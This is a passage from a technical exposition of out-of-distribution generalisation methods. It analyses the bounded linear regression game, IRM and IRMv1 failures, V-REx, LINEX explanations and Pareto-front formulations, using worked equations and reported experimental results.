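Write $w_{1i}^*$ and $w_{2i}^*$ for the two least-squares weights on feature $i$. At the equilibrium, the combined weight on that feature is

$$\bar w_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w_{1i}^* \text{ and } w_{2i}^* \text{ have opposite signs,} \\ \text{whichever of the two is smaller in size} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

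Put another way, $\bar w_i$ is the median of three numbers: the two least-squares weights and zero. The formula rests on three assumptions:

- In each environment, every feature has mean zero and no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.
- Both least-squares solutions lie within the bound.
- Any feature whose least-squares weight differs between the environments is uncorrelated with every other feature, in both environments.

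The last one is by far the most restrictive. It removes the cross terms from the squared error, so the loss splits into a separate part for each varying feature and one part for the features on which the environments agree. The game splits in the same way because the bound applies to each weight separately. It would not if the bound applied to the overall length of the weight vector.

The game is now over a single number, the sum. Each environment's loss is lowest when the sum equals its own least-squares weight and rises with distance on either side. Suppose those weights are −0.3 and 0.8. If the sum were positive, the first environment could lower its loss by reducing its number, which could not already be $-W$. If the sum were negative, the second environment could likewise raise its number. So the sum must be 0 at equilibrium. Even there, the first environment would gain by lowering the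 sum and the second by raising it, so the game is in equilibrium only when the first environment's number is $-W$ and the second's is $W$.

Now suppose the weights are 0.3 and 0.8. The second environment ends at $W$, with the sum still below its optimum of 0.8. The first plays $0.3 - W$, which is within its range, so the sum is 0.3.

### The game turn by turn

Here best-response training starts from zero and uses exact replies within the bound instead of single gradient steps. With least-squares weights of 0.8 and 0.3 and a bound of 2, play goes as follows:

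| Turn | Player that moves | First player (0.8) | Second player (0.3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Second | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | First | 1.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Second | 1.3 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | First | 1.8 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | Second | 1.8 | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| 7 | First | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | Second | 2.0 | −1.7 | 0.3 |

On turn 7 the first player would need 2.3 but can only go up to 2. The second player's reply brings the sum back to 0.3, and neither can improve after that. ERM on an equal mix of the two environments, with equal feature variances, gives 0.55.

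If the second weight is −0.3 instead, the players reach 2 and −2 after five turns and the sum is 0. ERM gives 0.25.

The convergence proof generalises the pattern in the table. Until one player reaches the bound, each player's number moves in a constant direction, changing on each turn by the gap between the two least-squares weights. Eventually one player reaches the bound, the other replies, and play stops. Features on which the environments agree settle on the first turn. *Linear Regression Games* gives $2W/\Delta$ as a limit on the number of turns, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap among the varying features. In the first example the limit is 2 × 2 / 0.5 = 8, which matches the number of turns exactly. In the second it is about 3.6 but play takes five turns, so the formula is only a rough guide to the total number of turns.

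If the bound is large enough, its size affects how long training takes but not the solution. This is an advantage over a penalty weight, which changes the solution.

If the features are correlated, the third assumption fails and the formula no longer applies, though the game still has an equilibrium. Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar show that a gradient-based procedure finds an equilibrium if the features have the same covariance matrix in both environments. They also claim convergence in some cases where one covariance matrix exceeds the other, but that argument uses an inequality that can fail when the two players deviate in opposite directions.

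### The guarantee against ERM

The main comparison with ERM concerns hidden confounders, which are unobserved variables that affect both the label and some of the features. Those features predict the label without causing it, and the strength of this association can change between environments. The ideal predictor uses the true causal weights and gives the confounded features zero weight.

*Linear Regression Games* proves that the bounded equilibrium is closer to this ideal than ERM is, except at a few mixes of the two environments where they tie. The proof assumes that the confounders act on the features through an orthogonal matrix, which keeps the confounded features uncorrelated. It does not cover features that are effects of the label.

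This is because both methods recover the causal weights. On each confounded feature, ERM's weight is a weighted average of the two environments' weights, so it lies between them. If the two weights have the same sign, the game's weight is the one smaller in magnitude, and ERM's is at least that large. If they have opposite signs, the game's weight is zero, while ERM's is zero only by coincidence. When the signs differ on every confounded feature, the game recovers the ideal predictor exactly from two environments, whereas IRM's guarantee for linear models generally needs more.

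### Experiments with causes and effects

Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar also tested the game on the case their proof leaves out. In the smallest experiment, one feature causes the label and the other is an effect of the label, so the target weights are (1, 0). The error is the squared distance between the learned weights and the target weights.

| Method | Weight on the cause | Weight on the effect | Error |
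|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded game, $W = 2$ | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Bounded game, $W = 5$ | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| IRM | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| ERM | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Unbounded game | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Replacing the hard bound with a penalty on the size of the weights gave almost the same result as ERM.

The unbounded game matches ERM here because the experiments used small gradient steps in place of exact replies. With these steps, the sum of the two players' weights moves by the sum of their gradients, which is nearly an ERM step. The sum settles where the gradients cancel, while the individual weights keep drifting apart. The game starts to differ from ERM only when these weights hit a bound.

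The bounded game's success is less impressive given how little label noise one environment had. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 in that environment and 2.0 in the other. ERM's weights are what one would expect if the effect were the label plus noise. In that case, least squares gives weights of about (0.96, 0.04) on the low-noise environment alone and (0.20, 0.80) on the high-noise one. The game took the smaller weight on the effect, which was already close to zero. A developer who had trained only on the low-noise environment would have done just as well, but could not have told from the data which environment to keep.

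A larger experiment used five causes and five effects, with a target weight of 1 on each cause and 0 on each effect. It also included invariant causal prediction (ICP), an older method that tests which sets of features have a stable relation to the label and keeps only the features it can confirm as causes. The table gives the mean errors over ten trials with 1,000 samples.

| Noise that differs between environments | Hidden confounders | ERM | IRM | ICP | Bounded game |
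|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the effects | No | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| In the effects | Yes | 1.19 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 0.55 |
| In the label | No | 4.51 | 3.04 | 5.00 | 0.03 |
| In the label | Yes | 4.35 | 2.88 | 5.00 | 0.05 |

The game beat ERM and IRM in all four settings. ICP was nearly exact in the first setting, but where its error was 5.00 it had accepted no features. The game did best where the label noise differed, as in the small experiment. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to IRM, whose original tuning procedure uses a validation environment with a different distribution. Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar had only two environments, so they tuned IRM on data held out from the training environments.

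With 20 samples, the game had the highest error of the four methods in every setting, between 6.14 and 9.31. Setting every weight to zero would have given an error of 5. With 250 samples, the game did about as well as ERM in the first two settings, but it needed at least 500 to do better than ERM in all four. Training always ran for 200 passes over the data, so a smaller dataset also meant fewer updates. Some of the failures may therefore have occurred because the weights had not yet reached the bound, and longer runs on the small datasets would have shown how many.

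### When spurious features agree in sign

The formula removes a feature only if its weight changes sign between the two environments. If a spurious feature's weight has the same sign in both, the game keeps the weight with the smaller magnitude, which may not be small.

In the regression example from the 2019 IRM paper, the equilibrium relies almost entirely on the wrong feature. The cause $X_1$ and effect $X_2$ are correlated, so the formula doesn't apply, but the equilibrium is easy to work out directly. It puts weights of about 0.09 on $X_1$ and 0.91 on $X_2$, against 0.06 and 0.94 for ERM. The target is (1, 0), so the equilibrium is closer to it than ERM, as expected, but only slightly.

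Colored MNIST has the same problem, because colour correlates with the label in the same direction in both training environments. In the two-bit version, the bounded linear game gives shape a weight of about 0.30 and colour about 0.51, compared with 0.29 and 0.60 under ERM. The prediction still follows colour whenever shape and colour disagree. The loss in the test environment falls only from 0.985 under ERM to 0.875 under the game, which is still much worse than always predicting 0.

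So "closer than ERM" is a weak guarantee. The size of the improvement depends on whether some training environment has a weak or reversed correlation, and neither training environment in Colored MNIST does. IRM, by contrast, is designed to remove the influence of colour completely.

### When a causal effect really varies

The game cannot distinguish a spurious feature from a cause whose strength varies between populations. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 0.8 units per dose in one population and 0.3 in another. The equilibrium model uses an effect of 0.3 for both. If the drug instead lowers blood pressure in one population and raises it in the other, the equilibrium model ignores the drug, even though it affects blood pressure in both.

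The cautious answer can still be defended. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, study regressions whose true coefficients vary, and look for the single set of weights that does best in the worst case. They measure success by explained variance, the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero. For one feature with variance 1, a weight $\beta$ and a true coefficient $b$, this is $2\beta b - \beta^2$. The game's weight of 0.3 explains 0.09 in the weaker population and 0.39 in the stronger, while ERM's 0.55 explains 0.03 and 0.58. No weight has a better worst case than 0.3.

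However, 0.55 is the better choice if the aim is to stay close to the best possible predictor in each population. Its excess squared error is about 0.06 in both, whereas the excess at 0.3 is 0 in one and 0.25 in the other. Preferring the more cautious 0.3 therefore depends on treating "predict nothing" as a safe default, which is reasonable for a trading model but much less so for a dosing model.

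Trading is one of the examples Meinshausen and Bühlmann give. They predicted the euro–dollar exchange rate a minute ahead from recent movements in twelve financial instruments. Ordinary least squares did well early in the training period but then got worse, even though it had more than half a million observations to fit 60 weights. The worst-case method, which used the training period split into three blocks, performed more evenly and did better on later data.

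The worst-case method's general solution is the point closest to zero among all weighted averages of the environments' coefficients, with distance measured by the covariance of the features. For one feature and two environments, this is the bounded game's solution. With several features the two can differ, because the game treats each feature separately. If the coefficients are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the game gives (0.5, 0.5) and the worst-case method gives (0.75, 0.75). Their worst-case explained variances are 1.0 and 1.125, so the game is more cautious than necessary. *Magging* (2014) describes the worst-case solution as a way of aggregating the environments' separate coefficients, which requires no game.

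### When there are more than two environments

With an odd number of environments, the combined weight on a feature is the median of the environments' least-squares weights. Environments whose least-squares weights are above the median end at $W$, and those below it end at $-W$. These cancel out, so the middle environment can bring the combined weight to its own least-squares value. With an even number, the combined weight follows from applying the two-environment rule to the two middle environments.

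With an odd number of environments, zero has no special role, so the equilibrium is no longer cautious. Suppose a spurious feature has weights of 0.9, 0.8 and −1.0 in three environments. The game gives it a weight of 0.8, even though the sign changes between environments. ERM on an equal mix gives 0.23, which is much closer to the ideal of zero. This example contradicts a claim in *Linear Regression Games*, made without a full proof, that the game's advantage over ERM extends to many environments.

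The game's answer can also depend on how the developer divides the data. With two environments whose weights are 0.8 and −0.3, the game gives 0. If the developer splits the first into two halves with the same distribution, the weights become 0.8, 0.8 and −0.3, and the game gives 0.8, even though the split adds no information. The worst-case method gives 0 in both cases, because splitting an environment doesn't change the set of possible averages. Adding a new environment can only leave that method's solution unchanged or move it closer to zero.

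### Explaining single predictions

A more natural use of the bounded game is explaining other models' predictions. LIME, a popular method for this, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output on each, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's weights show which features mattered near that input. But the alterations are random, so two nearly identical inputs can get quite different explanations.

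LINEX, the method in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, draws two random resamples from the altered copies and treats them as environments in a bounded game. It also limits the total size of the weights to keep explanations short. If that limit doesn't bind and the features vary independently in the copies, the same formula holds. A feature gets zero weight if the weights fitted to the two resamples have opposite signs, and otherwise it gets the one closer to zero.

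Caution suits this task better than it suits prediction. A person refused a loan may want to know what to change. If a small difference in their profile would turn "raise your income" into "lower your income", it is better to leave income out. The task doesn't require a feature to be causal in the outside world, so the problem of spurious features that agree in sign mostly goes away.

In a synthetic test, Dhurandhar and colleagues explained a function near a point where its slope along one axis changes abruptly and its slope along the other stays steady. They used a narrow and a wide neighbourhood of the point as the environments. Fitting each neighbourhood separately gave weights of (−0.033, 0.098) and (0.084, 0.102), and fitting the pooled data gave (0.029, 0.095). LINEX gave (0.0, 0.093).

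They then compared LINEX with LIME and several variants on five tabular, image and text datasets. LINEX was significantly better in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in 5. On the Iris flower data, the average difference between the explanations of neighbouring flowers fell from 0.319 with LIME to 0.044. Averaging LIME's explanations over the same resamples gave 0.143, so the game reduced the difference more than averaging alone. LINEX's explanations matched the model's outputs about as well as LIME's. LINEX took roughly 2.5 times as long to run but needed no extra queries to the model.

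The bound mattered little, as the theory predicts. For one flower, the explanation stayed the same for any bound above about 0.165, which is half the largest weight. With a smaller bound, the two players together could no longer reach that weight.

On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, LINEX's more stable explanations matched the model less closely. The average gap between the explanation's prediction and the model's was 0.100 for LINEX and 0.001 for MeLIME, a variant of LIME that uses more realistic copies. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that MeLIME was overfitting. As some evidence, they found that blanking out the pixels LINEX ranked highest changed the model's predictions more than blanking out MeLIME's. The opposite happened for some images near the boundary between two classes. For example, blanking out MeLIME's pixels made the model classify a sneaker as a sandal, while blanking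 out LINEX's left the prediction unchanged. Near a boundary, a cautious method can give little weight to the features that decide the model's prediction.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried LINEX on a financial institution's fraud detector. Experts found that the explanations made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices, especially in the direction of each feature's effect. They don't give the same count for LIME, but they report that LIME often got the direction wrong for a country-risk score. An explanation that an expert agrees with may also be unfaithful to the model, which may have learned something the expert would reject.

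## Why ERM plus an invariance penalty can miss the invariant predictor

The IRMv1 penalty is easier to satisfy than the IRM constraint it replaces. This does no harm on Colored MNIST with the usual 25% label noise, because the shape-only predictor has the lowest training loss of any predictor with zero penalty. With 10% label noise, a predictor that uses colour can also have zero penalty and a lower training loss, so no penalty weight will lead IRMv1 to the shape-only predictor.

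### A rival with zero penalty

Kamath and colleagues discovered this failure in the two-bit problem, and Chen and colleagues illustrate it with two training environments. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in both environments, while colour disagrees 11% of the time in one and 40% in the other. The losses below are squared errors without the factor of 1/2 that Kamath and colleagues use.

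Let $a$ be the correlation between shape and label, and $b_e$ the correlation between colour and label in environment $e$. A bit that is wrong with probability $\delta$ has correlation $1 - 2\delta$, so $a = 0.8$, and $b_e$ is 0.78 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second. For a predictor $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with $x_1$ for shape and $x_2$ for colour,

$$\mathbb{E}_e[f^2] = w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e w_1 w_2, \qquad \mathbb{E}_e[fY] = a w_1 + b_e w_2.$$

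IRMv1 checks whether multiplying $f$ by some number $c$ would lower the loss. The loss of $cf$ is $c^2\,\mathbb{E}_e[f^2] - 2c\,\mathbb{E}_e[fY] + 1$, which is lowest at $c = 1$ only if $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[fY]$. Zero penalty therefore requires, in each environment,

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e w_1 w_2 = a w_1 + b_e w_2.$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves $2a w_1 w_2 = w_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, then $w_1$ is either 0 or $a$, which gives the constant answer and the shape-only predictor $0.8x_1$. If $w_2 \neq 0$, then $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, and putting this back into either equation gives

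$$w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

With $a = 0.8$, the positive root gives the rival predictor, $0.625x_1 + 0.331x_2$. Kamath and colleagues first found such solutions numerically, and Léon Bottou, a co-author of the original IRM paper, then sent them this closed form.

The square root is real and non-zero only if $a^2 > 1/2$. In terms of the label noise $\alpha$, with $a = 1 - 2\alpha$, the rival exists when

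$$\alpha < \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.1464,$$

or in the mirror-image case above 0.8536. Colored MNIST, at 0.25, is safely outside this range. For logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues put the lower threshold at about 0.077.

When the penalty is zero, the loss simplifies to $1 - \mathbb{E}_e[fY]$. For the shape-only predictor this is $1 - a^2 = 0.36$ in every environment. For the rival it is $0.5 - 0.331\,b_e$, which varies by environment. The table adds the ERM solution and a test environment in which colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

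| Predictor | Loss, 11% colour noise | Loss, 40% colour noise | Average training loss | Summed IRMv1 penalty | Loss, 90% colour noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: $0.718x_1 + 0.208x_2$ | 0.272 | 0.375 | 0.323 | 0.00065 | 0.552 |
| Shape only: $0.8x_1$ | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0 | 0.360 |
| Rival: $0.625x_1 + 0.331x_2$ | 0.242 | 0.434 | 0.338 | 0 | 0.765 |

The rival has a lower IRMv1 objective than the shape-only predictor at every penalty weight, because their penalties are equal and the rival's average loss is lower. As the weight grows, the solution moves from ERM towards the rival, which relies more on colour than ERM does, so the penalty makes the test loss worse. Kamath and colleagues plotted the same movement for environments with 20% and 25% colour noise.

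### Why the check lets it through

The rival predictor isn't invariant in IRM's sense. When shape and colour both point to +1, it predicts 0.956, while the average label is 0.973 in the first environment and 0.862 in the second. When shape points to +1 and colour to −1, it predicts 0.294, while the averages are 0.053 and 0.714.

In the first environment, then, one prediction is slightly too low and the other much too high. The second prediction is made less often and is smaller, so the two errors pull the scale factor equally in opposite directions. In the second environment both errors change sign, and their effects again cancel. Changing the scale factor can't correct either error without worsening the other. IRM allows any classifier on top of the representation, including one that changes the two outputs separately. Such a classifier would improve the predictions in each environment,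 so IRM would reject the rival.

Adding environments doesn't fix this. The rival's weights do not depend on $b_e$, so it has zero penalty however reliable colour is. Extra environments can only change which zero-penalty predictor has the lowest average loss. By the two loss formulas, the rival has the lower loss whenever the average of $b_e$ exceeds $a\sqrt{2a^2 - 1} \approx 0.423$, which means average colour noise below about 29%, no matter how many environments there are.

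The failure comes from restricting the classifier, not from softening the constraint. The ensemble game has the same problem if its classifiers are too simple. Suppose the representation outputs the rival predictor's prediction and each environment can only multiply it by a number. An average multiplier of 1 is best in both environments, so the rival is an equilibrium. Linear classifiers on a larger learned representation don't rule out the rival either. Kamath and colleagues show that they accept exactly the same predictors as a scalar classifier. With unrestricted classifiers, the equivalence between equilibria and invariant predictors rules out the rival.

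It is less clear how much of this happens in real training. Kamath and colleagues trained small neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with 10% label noise and colour noise of 20% and 25%, using 100 random choices of hyperparameters and data splits. IRMv1 had clearly beaten ERM on the original problem. The exact solutions suggest it should do worse than ERM on this version, but the two did about equally well in the test environment. The predicted reversal was easier to see in a network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem.

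### The rival and the Pareto front

The rival and the shape-only predictor both have an IRMv1 penalty of 0, but the rival has a lower average training loss (0.338 versus 0.360). The rival dominates the shape-only predictor, so the shape-only predictor is not on the Pareto front and no trade-off between these two objectives can select it.

The shape-only predictor is Pareto optimal when the loss in each environment counts as a separate objective alongside the penalty. Chen and colleagues claim that the rival dominates it in this case too, but the table shows that the rival's loss in the second environment is 0.434, which is worse than the shape-only predictor's 0.360. The other zero-penalty solutions don't dominate it either. The constant answer has a loss of 1 in both environments, and the rival's mirror image, $0.625x_1 - 0.331x_2$, has losses of 0.758 and 0.566. Predictors that treat the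 two labels asymmetrically don't change the result.

If the penalty is ignored, $0.8x_1 + 0.1x_2$ beats the shape-only predictor in both environments, with losses of 0.314 and 0.356. In the environments that Kamath and colleagues used, the rival has losses of 0.302 and 0.335 and dominates the shape-only predictor on all three objectives. With colour noise of 11% and 40%, however, the rival wins only because averaging lets a large improvement in one environment outweigh a worse result in the other.

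### Equal losses rule the rival out

The rival's losses differ by 0.19 between the two training environments, and V-REx penalises exactly this kind of difference. Any predictor $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has the loss

$$R^e(f) = \big(w_1^2 + w_2^2 - 2aw_1 + 1\big) + 2w_2(aw_1 - 1)\,b_e.$$

Only the last term varies between environments. If the losses are equal while $b_e$ differs, that term must be zero, and the rest can be rewritten as

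$$R^e(f) = (1 - a^2) + (w_1 - a)^2 + w_2^2.$$

This is lowest at $w_1 = a$ and $w_2 = 0$, the shape-only predictor. So V-REx does not need IRMv1 here, whatever the label noise. However, its weight $\beta$ must exceed about 28 before the shape-only predictor scores better than the ERM solution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx alone resolves the two-bit failure, though they keep both penalties for practical reasons.

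### When the noise itself differs

In the regression example from the 2019 IRM paper, label noise differs between environments, so the causal predictor's losses differ too, and requiring exactly equal losses rules it out. With other noise levels, IRM still finds the causal predictor, but V-REx fails to find it at any penalty weight.

To see this, keep the same structure, with $Y$ equal to $X_1$ plus noise and $X_2$ equal to $Y$ plus noise, but give $X_1$ variance 1 in both environments. The noise in $Y$ has variance 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The noise in $X_2$ has variance 2 in the first and 1 in the second. For a linear predictor with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the loss is

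$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + (1 - w_2)^2\,\mathrm{Var}_e(\text{noise in } Y) + w_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}_e(\text{noise in } X_2).$$

The ERM solution is the average of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and its loss is 0.75 in both environments. Because the losses are equal, the V-REx penalty is zero, and V-REx returns the ERM solution whatever the penalty weight. The causal predictor, $X_1$ alone, has losses of 1 and 2. These losses increase both the ERM term, because they are higher, and the penalty, because they are unequal.

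IRMv1 handles this example correctly. The mean square of the ERM solution's predictions, $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$, is 1.75 in both environments, but $\mathbb{E}_e[fY]$ is 1.5 in the first and 2 in the second. The penalty is therefore positive, because the loss would fall in the first environment if the predictions were scaled down and in the second if they were scaled up. Repeating the subtraction from the two-bit problem shows that any linear predictor with zero penalty must have $w_2 = 0$, so the only such predictors are $X_1$ and the constant 0. If the noise variance of $X_2$ rises to 10 in a new environment where that of $Y$ is 1, the ERM and V-REx solution has a loss of 2.75 and the causal predictor has a loss of 1.

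REx performed poorly on linear regression tasks from the original IRM paper when the noise was unequal, but it performed well with hidden confounders and with inputs that mixed causes and effects. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* attributes the poor results to REx's inability to distinguish a bad fit from inherently noisy data. The paper's guarantees therefore include assumptions about noise. It proves that a linear predictor with equal losses across environments must have the causal weights if the label noise is the same in every environment and the environments include three distinct interventions on every input, each fixing that input at a set value. A more general theorem also assumes that the noise doesn't vary with the inputs, since otherwise a change in the mix of inputs would change the causal predictor's loss.

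IRM's advantage under unequal noise holds only when the noise leaves the average label unchanged at each feature value, as additive noise does in regression. Flipping labels at different rates changes that average. If shape disagreed with the label 10% of the time in one environment and 25% in another, the average label for the shape that signals +1 would be 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so shape would fail IRM's own condition.

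### Too few environments

A richer classifier removes the two-bit rival, but some failures affect IRM itself. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a classification model with two groups of hidden features. The invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features are normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label and the environment. The learner observes an invertible function of all these features and has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments.

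When that function and the representation are both linear, they prove a sharp threshold at $E = d_e$. If $E > d_e$, then under mild conditions every non-trivial solution that satisfies the IRM constraint uses only invariant features. If $E \le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some solution that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the ideal predictor, so IRM ranks it higher.

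A small example shows how this happens. Let the label be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let all features have variance 1. The single invariant feature has mean $Y$. Two environmental features have means $3Y$ and $Y$ in the first environment, and $Y$ and $3Y$ in the second. Each one's relation to the label changes, but their sum has mean $4Y$ and variance 2 in both environments. The log-odds that the label is +1, given the invariant feature $z$ and the sum $s$, are

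$$2z + 4s$$

in both. A classifier that uses $z$ and $s$ is right 99.9% of the time in training, compared with 84% for $z$ alone. If a new environment has means $Y$ and $-3Y$, the sum points the wrong way and accuracy falls to 16%.

The general proof relies on finding a direction in the environmental features whose mean, divided by its variance, is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one linear equation in $d_e$ unknowns, so a solution exists until the environments outnumber the environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a classifier using only these features can even beat the ideal predictor if the features are informative enough.

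A better classifier would not detect this problem, because in the example the full distribution of the label given $z$ and $s$, not just its average, is identical in the two environments. The predictor is therefore invariant by IRM's definition, so it is also an equilibrium of the ensemble game. V-REx fails on it too, because the two environments have equal variances and equal losses.

Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated data with three invariant and six environmental features. As the theorem predicts, IRM did about as well as ERM with up to six environments and much better with more, although it occasionally found the invariant solution with exactly six. The bound from the original IRM paper would have required more than nine environments. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

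Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor if there are finitely many possible inputs and the data distribution depends on some parameters through an analytic function (one that a power series describes locally). This seems to contradict the argument above, but it relies on the inputs being finite. A finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and it would take a coincidence for a misleading group to look stable in two environments. With continuous features, the learner can choose a direction to fit whatever environments it has. For continuous inputs, they prove only a much weaker result, which requires infinitely many training environments. Real images are closer to the continuous case, so the two-environment result gives little reason to expect that two environments are enough for them.

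### Choosing between invariant predictors

IRM can select a poor predictor even with all the right environments. Its constraint fixes how the label depends on the features but not how often each feature value occurs, and Kamath and colleagues based an example on this omission.

Two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$. No predictor that combines them is invariant, so IRM must use only one of them. The distribution of $X_1$ never changes, and predicting from it always gives a squared error of 0.94. But $X_2$ is 0 with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between −1/6 and 1/3, and predicting from it gives a squared error of $0.94 + 0.18\theta$.

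If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, $X_2$ has the lower training loss, so IRM selects it. In environments where $\theta$ approaches 1/3, $X_2$ is almost always 0 and the error approaches 1, which is no better than always predicting 0. The ensemble game has the same weakness because it also selects the equilibrium with the lowest training loss. Requiring the features to have the same distribution in every environment would select $X_1$, but Kamath and colleagues consider this too strict in general. It would rule out any useful predictor whenever the proportion of positive labels changes between environments.

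### Nonlinear representations

With nonlinear representations, more environments than features may no longer be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves well on almost all the training data and like ERM elsewhere:

1. Draw a ball around each training environment's mean for each label, in the space of environmental features, large enough to contain nearly all its data.
2. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features.
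3. Outside them, it outputs everything, and the classifier uses the same weights as ERM.

If the environmental features have variance 1 and the balls have radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ for some $\epsilon > 1$, the share of training data outside them is at most

$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon - 1)^2)/8\big).$$

With 100 environmental features and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about four examples in a million. In a new environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside, and the model behaves almost exactly like ERM. If the environmental correlations also reverse strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%.

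The invariance penalty for this predictor is tiny because it shrinks in proportion to $p^2$. Any reduction in training loss from using the extra features outside the balls shrinks only in proportion to $p$, so at a fixed penalty weight it can exceed the penalty. V-REx fails on the same construction because losses can differ between environments only on the few examples outside the balls.

Unlike the linear result, this one concerns the penalised objective. The predictor has a tiny but nonzero penalty, so the exact IRM constraint would exclude it, as would an exact equilibrium of the ensemble game with sufficiently flexible classifiers. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but gives no reason to think training would find it. To do so, a network would have to learn a sharp boundary around the training data from a handful of examples.

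Enforcing the constraint exactly doesn't solve this in practice, however. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with 25% label noise and colour noise of 10%, 20% and 30%, where both IRM and its scalar version find the shape-only predictor. They then changed each rate by at most half a percentage point, about as much as sampling error might. With the exact scalar constraint, the solution became the constant 0. For IRM itself, they expect that sampling noise will usually leave no exactly invariant predictor. IRMv1 with a moderate penalty weight gave nearly the same answer on both versions, but it also collapsed to 0 when the weight was large enough. Any method trained on real samples has to tolerate small violations of invariance, and that tolerance also admits the predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed.

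## The view that invariance is a choice on a Pareto front

Training with an invariance penalty can fail for two reasons. The desired predictor may not lie on the Pareto front of the chosen objectives, as happens with ERM and IRMv1 when label noise is low, or it may lie at a point on the front that the training method can't reach. Chen and colleagues' scheme, Pareto invariant risk minimisation (PAIR), first adds an objective that brings the desired predictor onto the front, then uses an optimiser, PAIR-o, that can steer towards a specified point on it.

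### Adding a third objective

Their new problem, IRMX, has three objectives:

$$\min_f\ \big(L_{\text{ERM}}(f),\ L_{\text{IRM}}(f),\ L_{\text{REx}}(f)\big).$$

The three objectives are the average training loss, the summed IRMv1 penalty and the variance of the environments' losses. The problem has no weights for combining them, so its solution is a whole Pareto front.

In the two-bit problem with 10% label noise and colour noise of 11% and 40%, the competing predictor that makes IRMv1 fail has a V-REx penalty of 0.009. The shape-only predictor's penalty is zero, so the competing predictor no longer dominates it once the V-REx penalty is an objective.

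Proposition 1 extends this to any level of label noise. In two-bit environments, both penalties are zero for exactly the predictors that are invariant in IRM's original sense, which are the shape-only predictor and the constant 0. Two environments are enough if colour is not equally reliable in both. The proof covers squared error and logistic loss, but only for odd predictors, whose output changes sign when both input bits do.

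For squared error, dropping that restriction breaks the equivalence, but the practical conclusion still holds. A predictor that outputs $0.8x_1$ when colour points to +1, and 0 otherwise, uses colour, yet with 10% label noise both of its penalties are zero. Its loss is 0.68 in every environment. The shape-only predictor has the lowest loss of all predictors with zero penalties, so it stays on the front.

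A more serious limitation is that the two-bit environments all have the same label noise. In the earlier regression example with unequal noise, the causal predictor has a V-REx penalty of 0.25, and no linear predictor makes both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties zero. The causal predictor is still on the IRMX front, since the only other linear predictor with zero IRMv1 penalty is the constant 0, which has a higher training loss. But a developer who asks for a tiny V-REx penalty steers away from the causal predictor. For squared error, Chen and colleagues prove that invariance implies equal losses only if the label's mean square and the distribution of the features are the same in every environment. In this example, the label's mean square is 2 in one environment and 3 in the other.

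V-REx solves the two-bit problem on its own, so their case for keeping IRMv1 is mainly empirical. They fixed the colour noise in one Colored MNIST environment at 10% and moved the noise in the other closer to 10%. Accuracy fell more sharply with V-REx than with IRMv1. They suggest that the gradient of the variance vanishes as the environments become alike, while IRMv1 keeps a usable signal. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the two-bit problem both penalties at the ERM solution shrink with the square of the difference in colour reliability. The regression example gives a better reason to keep IRMv1, because the ERM solution there satisfies V-REx but not IRMv1.

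### What a weighted sum can't reach

The usual way to handle several objectives is to add them up with fixed weights. Suppose there are only three possible predictors, scored by training loss plus $\lambda$ times an invariance penalty:

| Predictor | Training loss | Penalty | Score, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Score, $\lambda = 1.6$ | Score, $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
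| B | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.396 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

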